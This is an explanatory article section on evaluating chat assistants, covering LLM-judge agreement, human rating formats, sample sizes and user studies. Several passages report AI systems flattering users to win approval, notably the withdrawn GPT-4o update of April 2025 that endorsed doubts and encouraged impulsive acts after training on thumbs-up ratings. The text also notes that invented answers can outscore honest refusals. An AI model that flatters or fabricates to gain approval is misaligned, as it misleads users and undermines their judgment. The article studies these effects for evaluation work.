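Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement. In the same study, GPT-5-mini judged whether each agent message asked the user for information, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.87. The comparison is rough because the judge and the type of kappa were different, but ToolTurns showed a similar pattern for task completion.

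The easiest quality to score depends on the type of conversation. Vasselli and colleagues had GPT-4o rate single replies and compared its ratings with people's using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Tau was higher for relevance (0.63) than for content (0.44) in everyday conversations, but lower for relevance (0.55) than for content (0.61) in conversations based on supplied facts.

### Ten dimensions at DSTC 12

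Judges did much worse in the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC 12), a research competition that Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*. Students held 120 test conversations of about 15 turns with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and then rated the chatbots on ten dimensions. Competitors had to predict the ratings using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, a limit meant to encourage efficient methods.

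For their baseline, the organisers gave Llama 3 8B a one-line definition of each dimension and asked for all ten scores at once. Team 1 tried trained scoring models, prompted language models and a mixture of the two. Team 2 prompted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an explanation of what each score meant. The table shows the rank correlation between each entry's scores and the students' ratings.

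| Dimension | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

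The baseline won with an average of 0.168, ahead of Team 1 at 0.150 and Team 2 at 0.136. These averages ignore minus signs, so an entry that ranked skill the wrong way round still got credit. The organisers note that some competitors may have scored a dimension backwards. With the signs kept, the baseline still leads at 0.12, but Team 2 moves ahead of Team 1, at 0.09 to 0.06.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the questions were worded. Students answered whether their partner "had genuine empathy", and a student who doubts that machines feel anything could answer no however kind the replies were. The baseline was prompted to judge whether the chatbot showed understanding and compassion. Its prompt also defined skill and talent in almost the same words, yet one correlation was −0.10 and the other 0.10. With only 120 conversations, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

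All the automatic scorers rated the Mistral chatbot relatively highly, while the students ranked it significantly lower. The organisers think this is probably why correlations fell so much between the development conversations and the test. Scoring more conversations would have made the scorers' wrong ranking look more certain instead of averaging out the error. Stronger models would probably do better than these small ones, but the team should still check whether its judge consistently overrates any version.

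A second task at DSTC 12 covered safety. Systems gave each reply a risk score, and the organisers evaluated the systems by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random unsafe reply gets a higher risk score than a random safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On dialogues in eight languages, the best team reached 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the baseline, a small safety model called Llama Guard 3 1B.

On 437 replies that might break a local custom or law, the baseline scored 0.51 and both teams scored 0.48. The baseline was no better than chance, and a gap of 0.03 on so few replies could be noise. These scores are therefore weak evidence for the organisers' suggestion that training on general hazards made the teams' models lose some cultural knowledge. The hazards listed by the competition, such as violence and hate, also have little to do with mistakes like suggesting a pork recipe for a Ramadan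 dinner. A team that has tested its safety judge only on those hazards has no reason to trust it on customs.

### Rare failures

A judge can agree with people about almost every conversation and still miss most of the unsafe ones. Suppose people read 1,000 of version B's conversations and mark 20 as unsafe. The judge also flags 20, but only 8 of those are among the 20 that people marked. The judge and the people agree on 976 of the 1,000 conversations, yet the judge misses 12 of the 20 unsafe ones.

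| | People say unsafe | People say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says unsafe | 8 | 12 |
| Judge says safe | 12 | 968 |

The judge and the people agree on 976 of the 1,000 conversations, or 97.6 per cent. But chance alone would produce 96.08 per cent agreement, so kappa is only about 0.39. A judge that labelled every conversation safe would have a higher raw agreement, 98 per cent, but a kappa of 0.

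Recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the judge catches, is 40 per cent (8 out of 20). Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, is also 40 per cent.

The judge's total of 20 is correct only because its misses and false alarms cancel out, which they would not do for a more dangerous version. If a new version had 40 unsafe conversations in 1,000, a judge with the same error rates would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the 960 safe ones, for a total of about 28. The judge's count would rise by only 40 per cent, although the number of unsafe conversations had doubled. A team that knows the judge's error rates can use statistical methods to correct such counts.

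The team can measure precision by reading only the 20 flagged conversations. Measuring recall takes much more reading, because the 12 missed cases are among the other 980 conversations, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain about one. The team could instead plant known dangers, such as the board that held raw chicken, and count how many the judge catches. Planted dangers may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this method could overstate recall.

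*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) found a similar pattern in several languages. Language models played both the user and the chatbot in about 36,000 conversations in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Annotators checked 100 conversations per language for eight kinds of fault, and six language models judged the same conversations with the same instructions.

The study used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

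F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

In the invented example, F1 is 0.40 for finding unsafe conversations and 0.99 for recognising safe ones. The six models had F1 scores above 0.8 for recognising that a fault was absent, but even the best scored below 0.4 for finding a lack of empathy, poor common sense or irrelevance. Their accuracy was still mostly above 85 per cent. The models were much better at finding false claims and unintelligible replies.

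In one obvious example of a missed fault, a user asked for recent data on global religious trends, and the chatbot replied by asking whether the user had seen any. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 and praised its relevance. The human score was 3.5, with a note that the chatbot had not answered the question.

People also found subtle faults hard to identify. In the four languages with two annotators, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.39 to 0.54 for lack of empathy, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for false claims. The annotators still did significantly better than the best model on every kind of fault except unsafe content.

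For overall quality, GPT-4.1 had the highest rank correlation with people's ratings, at 0.47, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest, at 0.30. But GPT-4.1 had an advantage, because Mendonça and colleagues had used its fault labels to choose which conversations the annotators saw. The sample therefore probably under-represented faults that GPT-4.1 could not detect.

The models' correlations with people were highest in Portuguese and lowest in French. This doesn't prove the models are better at Portuguese, because each language had only one or two annotators and the chatbots' quality also varied by language. Some Qwen chatbots, for example, mixed Chinese or English words into their German. A team with users in several languages should check its judge in each one.

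### When judges agree with one another

A team without human labels might use several judges and trust them if they agree. Hy-MultiTurn, a set of 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns, has an impressive example of such agreement. Each conversation ends with a request that depends on earlier details. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A reply that recommends lilies fails because they are toxic to cats.

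In five of the benchmark's six categories, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each judged whether replies met a long list of such requirements. Across 77,481 decisions, pairs of judges agreed 94.1 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two scorers, was 0.835. Qwen was three or four points more lenient than the others, but the three judges' rankings of 22 model configurations correlated at 0.98 or higher.

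These figures show that the choice of judge hardly affects the ranking, but not that the verdicts are right. For example, if the list of toxic flowers left one out, all three judges could pass a reply that recommended that flower. People spot-checked failures when Ye and colleagues selected the tasks, but the study reports no measure of agreement between the three judges and human labels.

In a study in Rwanda, five language models and local clinicians answered medical questions from community health workers. Six other clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria and discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. Five LLM judges also scored the answers, using the same rubric. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.53 between two judges and 0.32 between two clinicians, but only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician.

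One criterion was whether an answer avoided bias based on age, sex, ethnicity or similar factors. The judges gave full marks to nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers, but the clinicians found bias in some. The judges' near-unanimity indicates accuracy only if the clinicians were wrong, and the study has no independent standard for checking who was right.

Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, and the best weighted combination of judges met it on 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8 criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on 8. The test compares average scores, so a judge that passes may still disagree with clinicians about particular answers.

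A team can correct a consistently harsh judge by adding a constant to its scores, but it can't correct a judge that gives every answer a 5, because those scores don't show which answers are biased. Newer judges may do better than these five, and a more specific question might also help. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that Williams and colleagues discuss, clinicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for each case, and GPT-4.1 matched human judges on all 34 types of criterion that the developers checked. To test for demographic bias, a team could submit the same symptoms for two patients of different ethnicity and check whether the advice changes without a medical reason.

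### Length and family

The Rwandan study also measured whether evaluators favour long answers and answers from their own kind. The table gives odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means the evaluator was more likely to score such answers higher.

| Evaluator | Answer one standard deviation longer | Answer from the evaluator's own family |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 2.65 (answers by people) |
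| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 1.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | No Claude answers in the study |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 0.79 |

If an answer of average length has a 50 per cent chance of scoring at least 4, one standard deviation of extra length raises that chance to 77 per cent when Gemini scores it and 55 per cent when the clinicians do. Longer answers can be better because they leave less out, which may explain the clinicians' small preference for them. Length raised the scores from Gemini, Claude and GPT-OSS much more, despite instructions not to reward it.

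The figures for model families are harder to interpret, because a judge may score its own family's answers highly when they are good. Similarly, the clinicians' preference for human answers, the strongest preference in the table, could reflect local knowledge in those answers.

To account for this, Ye and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how capable each model was. Suppose a Qwen judge scores a Qwen model 5 points higher than other judges do, but also scores models from other families 4 points higher. Only the remaining point could be favouritism. After this adjustment, the average difference in their data was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Narrow yes-or-no requirements may leave less room for favouritism than a general score from 1 to 5.

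The team has more reason to worry about length than about favouritism, which should largely cancel out because versions A and B come from the same family. Training for variety may have made B's replies longer.

Altered replies can expose such weaknesses. Vasselli and colleagues took good human replies and shuffled the words, repeated the previous speaker's message or added a label such as "teacher:" at the start. They checked whether each scoring method gave the original a higher score.

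On everyday conversations, two ways of scoring with GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well. Tau was 0.56 when the model gave a single whole-number score and 0.53 when each score was weighted by its probability. But the whole-number version failed to prefer the original over the labelled reply 27 per cent of the time, often because it gave both the same score. The weighted version failed 3 per cent of the time. Comparing the two versions only with human ratings would have missed this difference.

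The cooking team can run a similar test by adding a few sentences with no new information to 50 of A's replies. If the judge's helpfulness scores rise and version B's replies are longer than A's, part of any lead B has may come from length.

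## Having people rate finished conversations

The team needs human ratings both to check its LLM judge and to learn what people think of versions A and B. It can save people's conversations with each version and ask raters to rate them. The results will depend on the format of the question, who the raters are, and how many conversations they see.

### Scales, side-by-side choices and marked faults

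Like an LLM judge, a rater can score one conversation on a scale, such as 1 to 5, or pick the better of two side by side. In behaviour marking, the rater notes whether each of the assistant's replies contains a particular fault. If version B offers a cheese bake to a user who ruled out dairy, a rater might give it a 2 for coherence or choose version A in a comparison, but only behaviour marking records what went wrong and in which turn.

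People use scales differently, so one rater's 3 can be another's 4. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tried to avoid this problem in *ACUTE-EVAL* by having raters compare whole conversations. The rater sees two conversations on one screen, with the chatbots' turns in colour and the users' turns in grey, and answers a single question by choosing one of the chatbots.

They concluded that comparisons can detect smaller differences than scales, but their results were mixed. When chatbots and people discussed topics from Wikipedia, comparisons found significant differences between 8 pairs of speakers, and scales found them between 6. In small talk, when the question was which speaker was more engaging, scales separated 5 of 9 pairs and comparisons only 3. Comparisons separated all 9 when each chatbot had talked to itself instead of to a person. However, one of the chatbots conversed badly with itself,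 which made it look much worse than it was with people.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, tested all three formats on the same conversations, and comparisons performed worst. Students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots. Experienced crowd workers then scored whole conversations and single replies on scales, compared conversations side by side, and marked which of 16 behaviours each reply showed (a method called ABC-Eval). Each significance test covered one pair of chatbots and one quality or behaviour. The table adds up the results for all six pairs.

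| Format | Significant differences | Median rater time per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, whole conversation | 18 of 48 tests | 2.8 minutes |
| Scale, each reply | 26 of 48 tests | 19.9 minutes |
| Side-by-side comparison | 6 of 48 tests | 4.4 minutes |
| Behaviour marking (ABC-Eval) | 53 of 96 tests | 15.2 minutes, for a shortened list |

Comparisons did badly partly because each test used only about 32 pairs of conversations. With 32 pairs and no ties, one chatbot has to win 23 times, or 72 per cent, before the result is significant. The study also gave each format the same number of conversations instead of the same amount of rater time. In the time it takes to mark behaviours in one conversation, a rater could score five conversations on a scale, so the table doesn't show which format detects the most differences per hour of rating.

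Two raters also agreed more often about most of the behaviours than about scale scores or comparisons, and the behaviour marks best predicted the ratings given by the students who had held the conversations. Finch and colleagues recommend using a simple scale for overall quality and marking whichever behaviours a researcher wants to study. The cooking team could mark only contradictions and forgotten facts, which would take much less time than marking the full list.

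The chatbots in that study made common-sense errors in 15 to 20 per cent of their replies. Current assistants make far fewer, so a team would have to mark many more conversations to detect a difference between two versions.

### Who should rate

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) compares ratings from the 46 students who held the conversations with ratings of the same conversations from 32 crowd workers, 8 students who had only read them, and 3 chatbot developers. Student readers may be hard to recruit, since many students would chat with a bot for money but few would read other people's chats.

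The groups seldom agreed closely about single conversations, with Krippendorff's alpha between two groups rarely above 0.5, whichever format they used. Finch and colleagues also measured how far apart each group placed each pair of chatbots, in standard deviations, to see whether the groups agreed about the chatbots themselves. If crowd workers put one chatbot 0.4 ahead of another and students put it 0.3 ahead, the groups differ by 0.1. The differences between groups were mostly below 0.2 with scales, as long as developers were not involved, and larger with side-by-side comparisons.

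Comparisons may look less stable here because there were fewer of them. Each group supplied at most 200 comparisons but up to 400 scale ratings, and results from smaller samples vary more.

The developers' ratings differed most from those of the other groups. On grammar, for example, they placed the chatbots 1.10 standard deviations apart on average, while the other groups placed them 0.43 to 0.58 apart. Developers may notice flaws that other people miss, but there were only three of them, so the result could also reflect personal habits. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think of a chatbot. On whether a chatbot contradicted itself, the crowd workers' ratings most closely matched those of the students who had only read the conversations. Taking part in a conversation may make it harder to judge contradictions with detachment.

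None of the four groups had a task they needed help with. To judge usefulness, the cooking team should recruit people who regularly cook for family or friends, because they will notice when a recipe needs three pans at once.

### Questions, blinding and attention checks

Small changes in wording can affect the answers. Li and colleagues tried 13 questions on pairs of conversations in which a person was clearly better than a weak chatbot. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6 per cent of raters gave the most common answer. That share was 86.7 per cent when they asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting. With only about 20 answers per wording, the gap could be chance, but a trial this small is easy to run and can expose a confusing question early.

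Asking people to rate several dimensions at once can cause a halo effect, as it does in LLM judges. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, secretly included replies that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a reply less accurate or consistent.

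A method that makes ratings more consistent can also strengthen the halo effect, in which a rater's judgment of one quality influences their judgment of another. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had some raters use a six-point scale and others score each reply against a human-written reply worth 100 points. The second method raised agreement about coherence from 0.77 to 0.92, on a measure where 1 is perfect. But the rank correlation between readability and coherence scores also rose, from 0.10 to 0.79. The researchers suspect that raters relied too heavily on the number 100 when scoring both qualities.

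The team can reduce the halo effect by assigning each dimension to different raters, or at least by asking about each one in a separate pass. ABC-Eval divided its 16 behaviours among eight tasks. A separate group of raters can answer the overall question.

Raters should not know which version they are reading. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people read an AI's advice about a personal conflict, labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The human label raised the quality rating by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, although the texts were identical. A label such as "new version" could have a similar effect. The team should also put each version on the left in a random half of the comparisons.

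Training helps raters apply a definition consistently. Before each ABC-Eval task, raters worked through three practice conversations and saw an explanation of every mistake they made. Those who made too many mistakes in the third were not allowed to do the task.

Attention checks catch raters who aren't reading the conversations. Li and colleagues began with a comparison with an obvious answer and discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong. The mismatched replies from Hosking and colleagues served the same purpose, and raters scored them below the other reply more than 97 per cent of the time. Neither check would catch a rater who pastes the conversations into a chatbot and copies its answers.

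### How many conversations are enough

Suppose people prefer B in 55 per cent of comparisons. If the team collects 200 and B wins 110, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with a slight preference for A. A standard formula, from a statistics handbook published by NIST, the US standards agency, gives the number of comparisons needed. In its two-sided form it is

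N = ((1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

Here p₀ is 0.5, the share of wins if people have no preference, and p₁ is the share the team wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of announcing a preference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real preference of size p₁, called 80 per cent power.

For a 55 per cent preference, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780 comparisons. Detecting a 60 per cent preference takes about 195, so halving the distance from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

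The formula assumes independent judgements and no ties. If raters call 30 per cent of pairs ties, the team needs about 1,110 comparisons to get 780 decisions. Crowd workers in the evaluator-group study received $1.43 per comparison, so this would cost nearly $1,600.

Showing the same few conversations to many people is a tempting shortcut. Suppose the team has 78 pairs of conversations and asks ten people about each, for 780 judgements. If A forgot the dairy rule in one of those pairs, all ten may vote for B, and the team has learned about one lapse ten times over. The judgements are worth about as much as

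N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where k is the number of ratings per pair and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same pair. With k at 10 and ρ at 0.3, the 780 judgements are worth about 210. That is enough to detect a 60 per cent preference but not one of 55 per cent.

Research on machine translation supports spreading ratings across more items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. But the best balance depends on the question. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more items worked better when the researchers counted wins, while more ratings per item worked better when they measured how far a model's scores were from people's. The second measure requires a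 good estimate of what people think of each item, so the Artificial Hivemind researchers had good reason to collect 25 ratings for every reply.

A study also needs enough different raters. If one person supplies a quarter of the judgements and dislikes long replies, that dislike will not average out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, and the budget needed for a significant result rose. On one dataset, the best number of ratings per item went from 40 to 100. The cooking team should limit how many comparisons any one person can do.

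### When raters disagree

Disagreement between raters can come from carelessness, a vague question or real differences of taste. All three lower the agreement score, so to tell the causes apart, the team has to look at who disagrees and about what.

Careless raters get easy cases wrong as well as hard ones. The remedy is to remove their work under a rule written before the results come in. Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In three of the four rating methods that Santhanam and Shaikh tested, people who took less time than average were more consistent with each other than slower people. However, the faster groups were also larger, which may have raised their consistency scores.

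If careful raters disagree, their reasons may show that they answered different questions. One might judge whether a menu was "suitable" by the £15 budget, and another by the guest's nut allergy. In that case, the team should split the question in two rather than remove raters, and try the new questions on a few new conversations before continuing.

Other disagreements remain after any rewording. Some cooks want five ideas to choose from, and others want one recipe and no discussion. They will give consistent answers if they see the same conversation again a week later, whereas a careless rater's answers will vary. A rule that discards anyone who often disagrees with the majority would therefore remove people with real but less common preferences. The team should report such a split, because an average could hide that B suits one kind of user and annoys another. It should also recruit raters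 with each preference in roughly the proportions found among its users.

### Confident errors

Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by telling language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who didn't see this instruction, looked for errors in the replies, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves more carefully.

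The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the reply sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' careful check found fewer. The cautious replies were often shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were looking for, and the models are now old. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model, because checking a claim takes effort and a confident tone makes that effort seem unnecessary.

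When raters gave only an overall score, false claims had little effect on it. In a separate test, one group marked errors in 900 texts and another scored the same texts for quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. An assistant that invents an answer could therefore score higher overall than one that admits it can't help.

### Flattery

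People also tend to rate an assistant higher when it is sycophantic, meaning that it takes their side. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either endorsed what they had done or questioned it. In the other two, they imagined being someone whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be wrong. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. Those replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

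In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If people had been asked which assistant was most useful, they might have picked a different one.

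Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, and gave the fourth no added instructions. They measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one version and rated it from 1 to 5.

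| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Notable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Respect 3.66, satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| No added instruction | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 (both the highest) |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | Respect 4.47 |

The most accurate version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy test and the discussions covered different questions. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement.

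Neither flattering version was rated significantly higher than the one with no added instruction, which already agreed with users often. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that perceived quality improved as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when the praise became excessive. People seem to like support and dislike obvious fawning, so ratings may penalize the worst flattery but reward subtler flattery.

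In the experiments by Cheng and by Naveed, the raters were also the people being agreed with, or imagined that they were. An outside rater has less at stake and may be less swayed by agreement. The team could test this by having both the user and an outsider rate the same conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval can mislead even a developer with far more data than the cooking team will have, as a well-documented failure at OpenAI shows. In late April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it a few days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

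OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened before the release. Automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who had talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the positive results.

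OpenAI thinks several changes to training combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it, much as version B is likely to do well on the reward model that helped train it.

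The episode doesn't show that expert impressions are better than data, because the testers who had doubts were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody identified sycophancy as the problem during testing. The account also omits how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Their unease was a good reason to investigate before release, and a targeted test could then have shown whether it was justified. OpenAI has since said that it would add such tests and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good.

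### What wins a public vote

Public voting arenas collect side-by-side preferences on a much larger scale. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula that also underlies reward models.

Votes depend partly on how a reply is presented. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the site's ranking for length and formatting, which changed the order of the models. A later analysis by Arena, which runs the site, also adjusted for emoji and tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun.

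To make such an adjustment, researchers add a term for style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ · d))),

where r_A and r_B are the models' ratings, d is the difference between the two replies in some feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ is how strongly that feature goes with winning. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a model of this kind with 13 features to about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. Between two equally rated models, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 52.6 per cent of the time.

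Varied vocabulary was somewhat more strongly associated with winning, equivalent to a 53.9 per cent win rate. It was measured as the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, which is distinct-1 with the effect of length largely removed. This measures variety within one reply, so it doesn't show that voters would notice or value B's wider choice of dishes. Specialised terms can also raise the score, and better answers may contain more of them.

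Including all the features in the formula moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The adjusted ranking was not clearly a better guide to ability. Among 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with that index fell from 0.72 to 0.64 after the adjustment. If strong models tend to organise their answers well, removing the effect of formatting also removes some evidence of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

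Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning after a single turn, but only 3.1 per cent higher odds after several. Visitors decide whether to continue, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways. Still, a team that wants to evaluate whole conversations should be cautious with votes on single replies, which made up almost nine-tenths of the French data.

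Formatting may sway people less than it sways LLM judges. In a small check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared formatted text with plain prose in 30 pairs and preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time (margin of error 13 points). Four of the five LLM judges preferred it 17 to 40 points more often than the people did. The cooking team could test whether formatting affects its own raters by showing some of them B's replies without the bold text and headings.

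### Which dimensions to give to which raters

Ordinary raters are most reliable when they can judge a fault from the conversation alone. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement was 0.94 on whether a reply refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Both figures are Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Unlike kappa, AC1 can stay high when a fault is rare, so the 0.94 may partly reflect how seldom models refused. Higher agreement on refusals still makes sense, since anyone can recognise one. The cooking team can also ask trained crowd workers to mark contradictions, repeated advice and forgotten requests, since these are visible in the conversation too.

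Factual accuracy needs a different procedure. Someone should list the claims in a conversation and check each against a reliable source, preferably without seeing the confidently worded sentence it came from. Parts of helpfulness that have a right answer should be checked the same way. For example, a shop's price list can show whether the items on the shopping list cost less than £15, while people who cook can say whether they would want to eat the result.

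Rating safety often requires an expert, because raters can't mark a danger they don't know about. Many home cooks would see nothing wrong with advice to leave cooked rice on the counter overnight, which can cause food poisoning. A food-safety specialist could list such dangers, and trained raters could then look for them in a large number of conversations. The specialist would still need to read a random sample, in case the assistant makes a mistake that isn't on the list.

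It is harder to decide who should rate empathy and respect. The user knows best whether a reply felt kind, but flattery also raises users' ratings. The team can ask users how the conversation felt and ask outside raters a narrower question, such as whether the assistant mentioned the two vegetarian guests before it praised the beef.

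## Testing the assistant with people who use it

A rater who reads a finished conversation sees only what the user typed and what the assistant replied. Suppose a user asks version B for a cheap dinner for six, gets a recipe for baked pasta and says thanks. The rater gives the reply full marks. But the user forgot to mention that the oven is broken, and ends up ordering pizza. Another user might follow every recipe and, after three months, feel unable to plan a dinner without help. The transcripts show neither problem. The team has to give people the assistant and measure what happens to find out what users leave out, misread, ignore or come to rely on.

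### Designing a user study

People should have a reason to do the task well. The cooking team could recruit people who expect guests within the next week. Giving everyone the same invented task makes the results easier to compare, but people may care less about the answer, so a small bonus for success helps.

A test should assign people to versions of the assistant at random. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 visits to a public symptom-checking website where people could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversational tool based on a language model. People who choose the conversational tool may differ in age or illness from those who choose the questionnaire, so any difference in what they do next may not be due to the tool. Random assignment removes this problem by making the groups alike on average before they start.

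A control group shows how well people do without the assistant, using recipe sites, cookbooks or memory. When 70 per cent of version B's users serve a dinner that suits their guests and budget, B has helped only if that share would have been lower without it.

The outcome should be something a person can check, such as whether the dinner fed six people for £15 and contained no dairy. Satisfaction is a poor substitute. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The groups were small, but the physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and much alike.

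Before collecting data, the team should preregister the study by publishing its main outcome, sample size, rules for excluding people and planned analysis. Otherwise the team could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that favours B. If the outcomes are independent and the versions are equally good, the chance that at least one outcome shows a significant difference at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

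For an outcome that each person either achieves or doesn't, an approximate formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent takes about 350 people per group, or 1,050 with a control group. The team should also report how many people drop out of each group. If version B frustrates impatient users into leaving, the people who remain will make it look better than it is.

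### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. The trial tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. It randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

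Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The study collected 600 answers from each of the four groups.

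The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average. Command R+ did worst alone but best in conversation. The margins of error in conversation are about 6 points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

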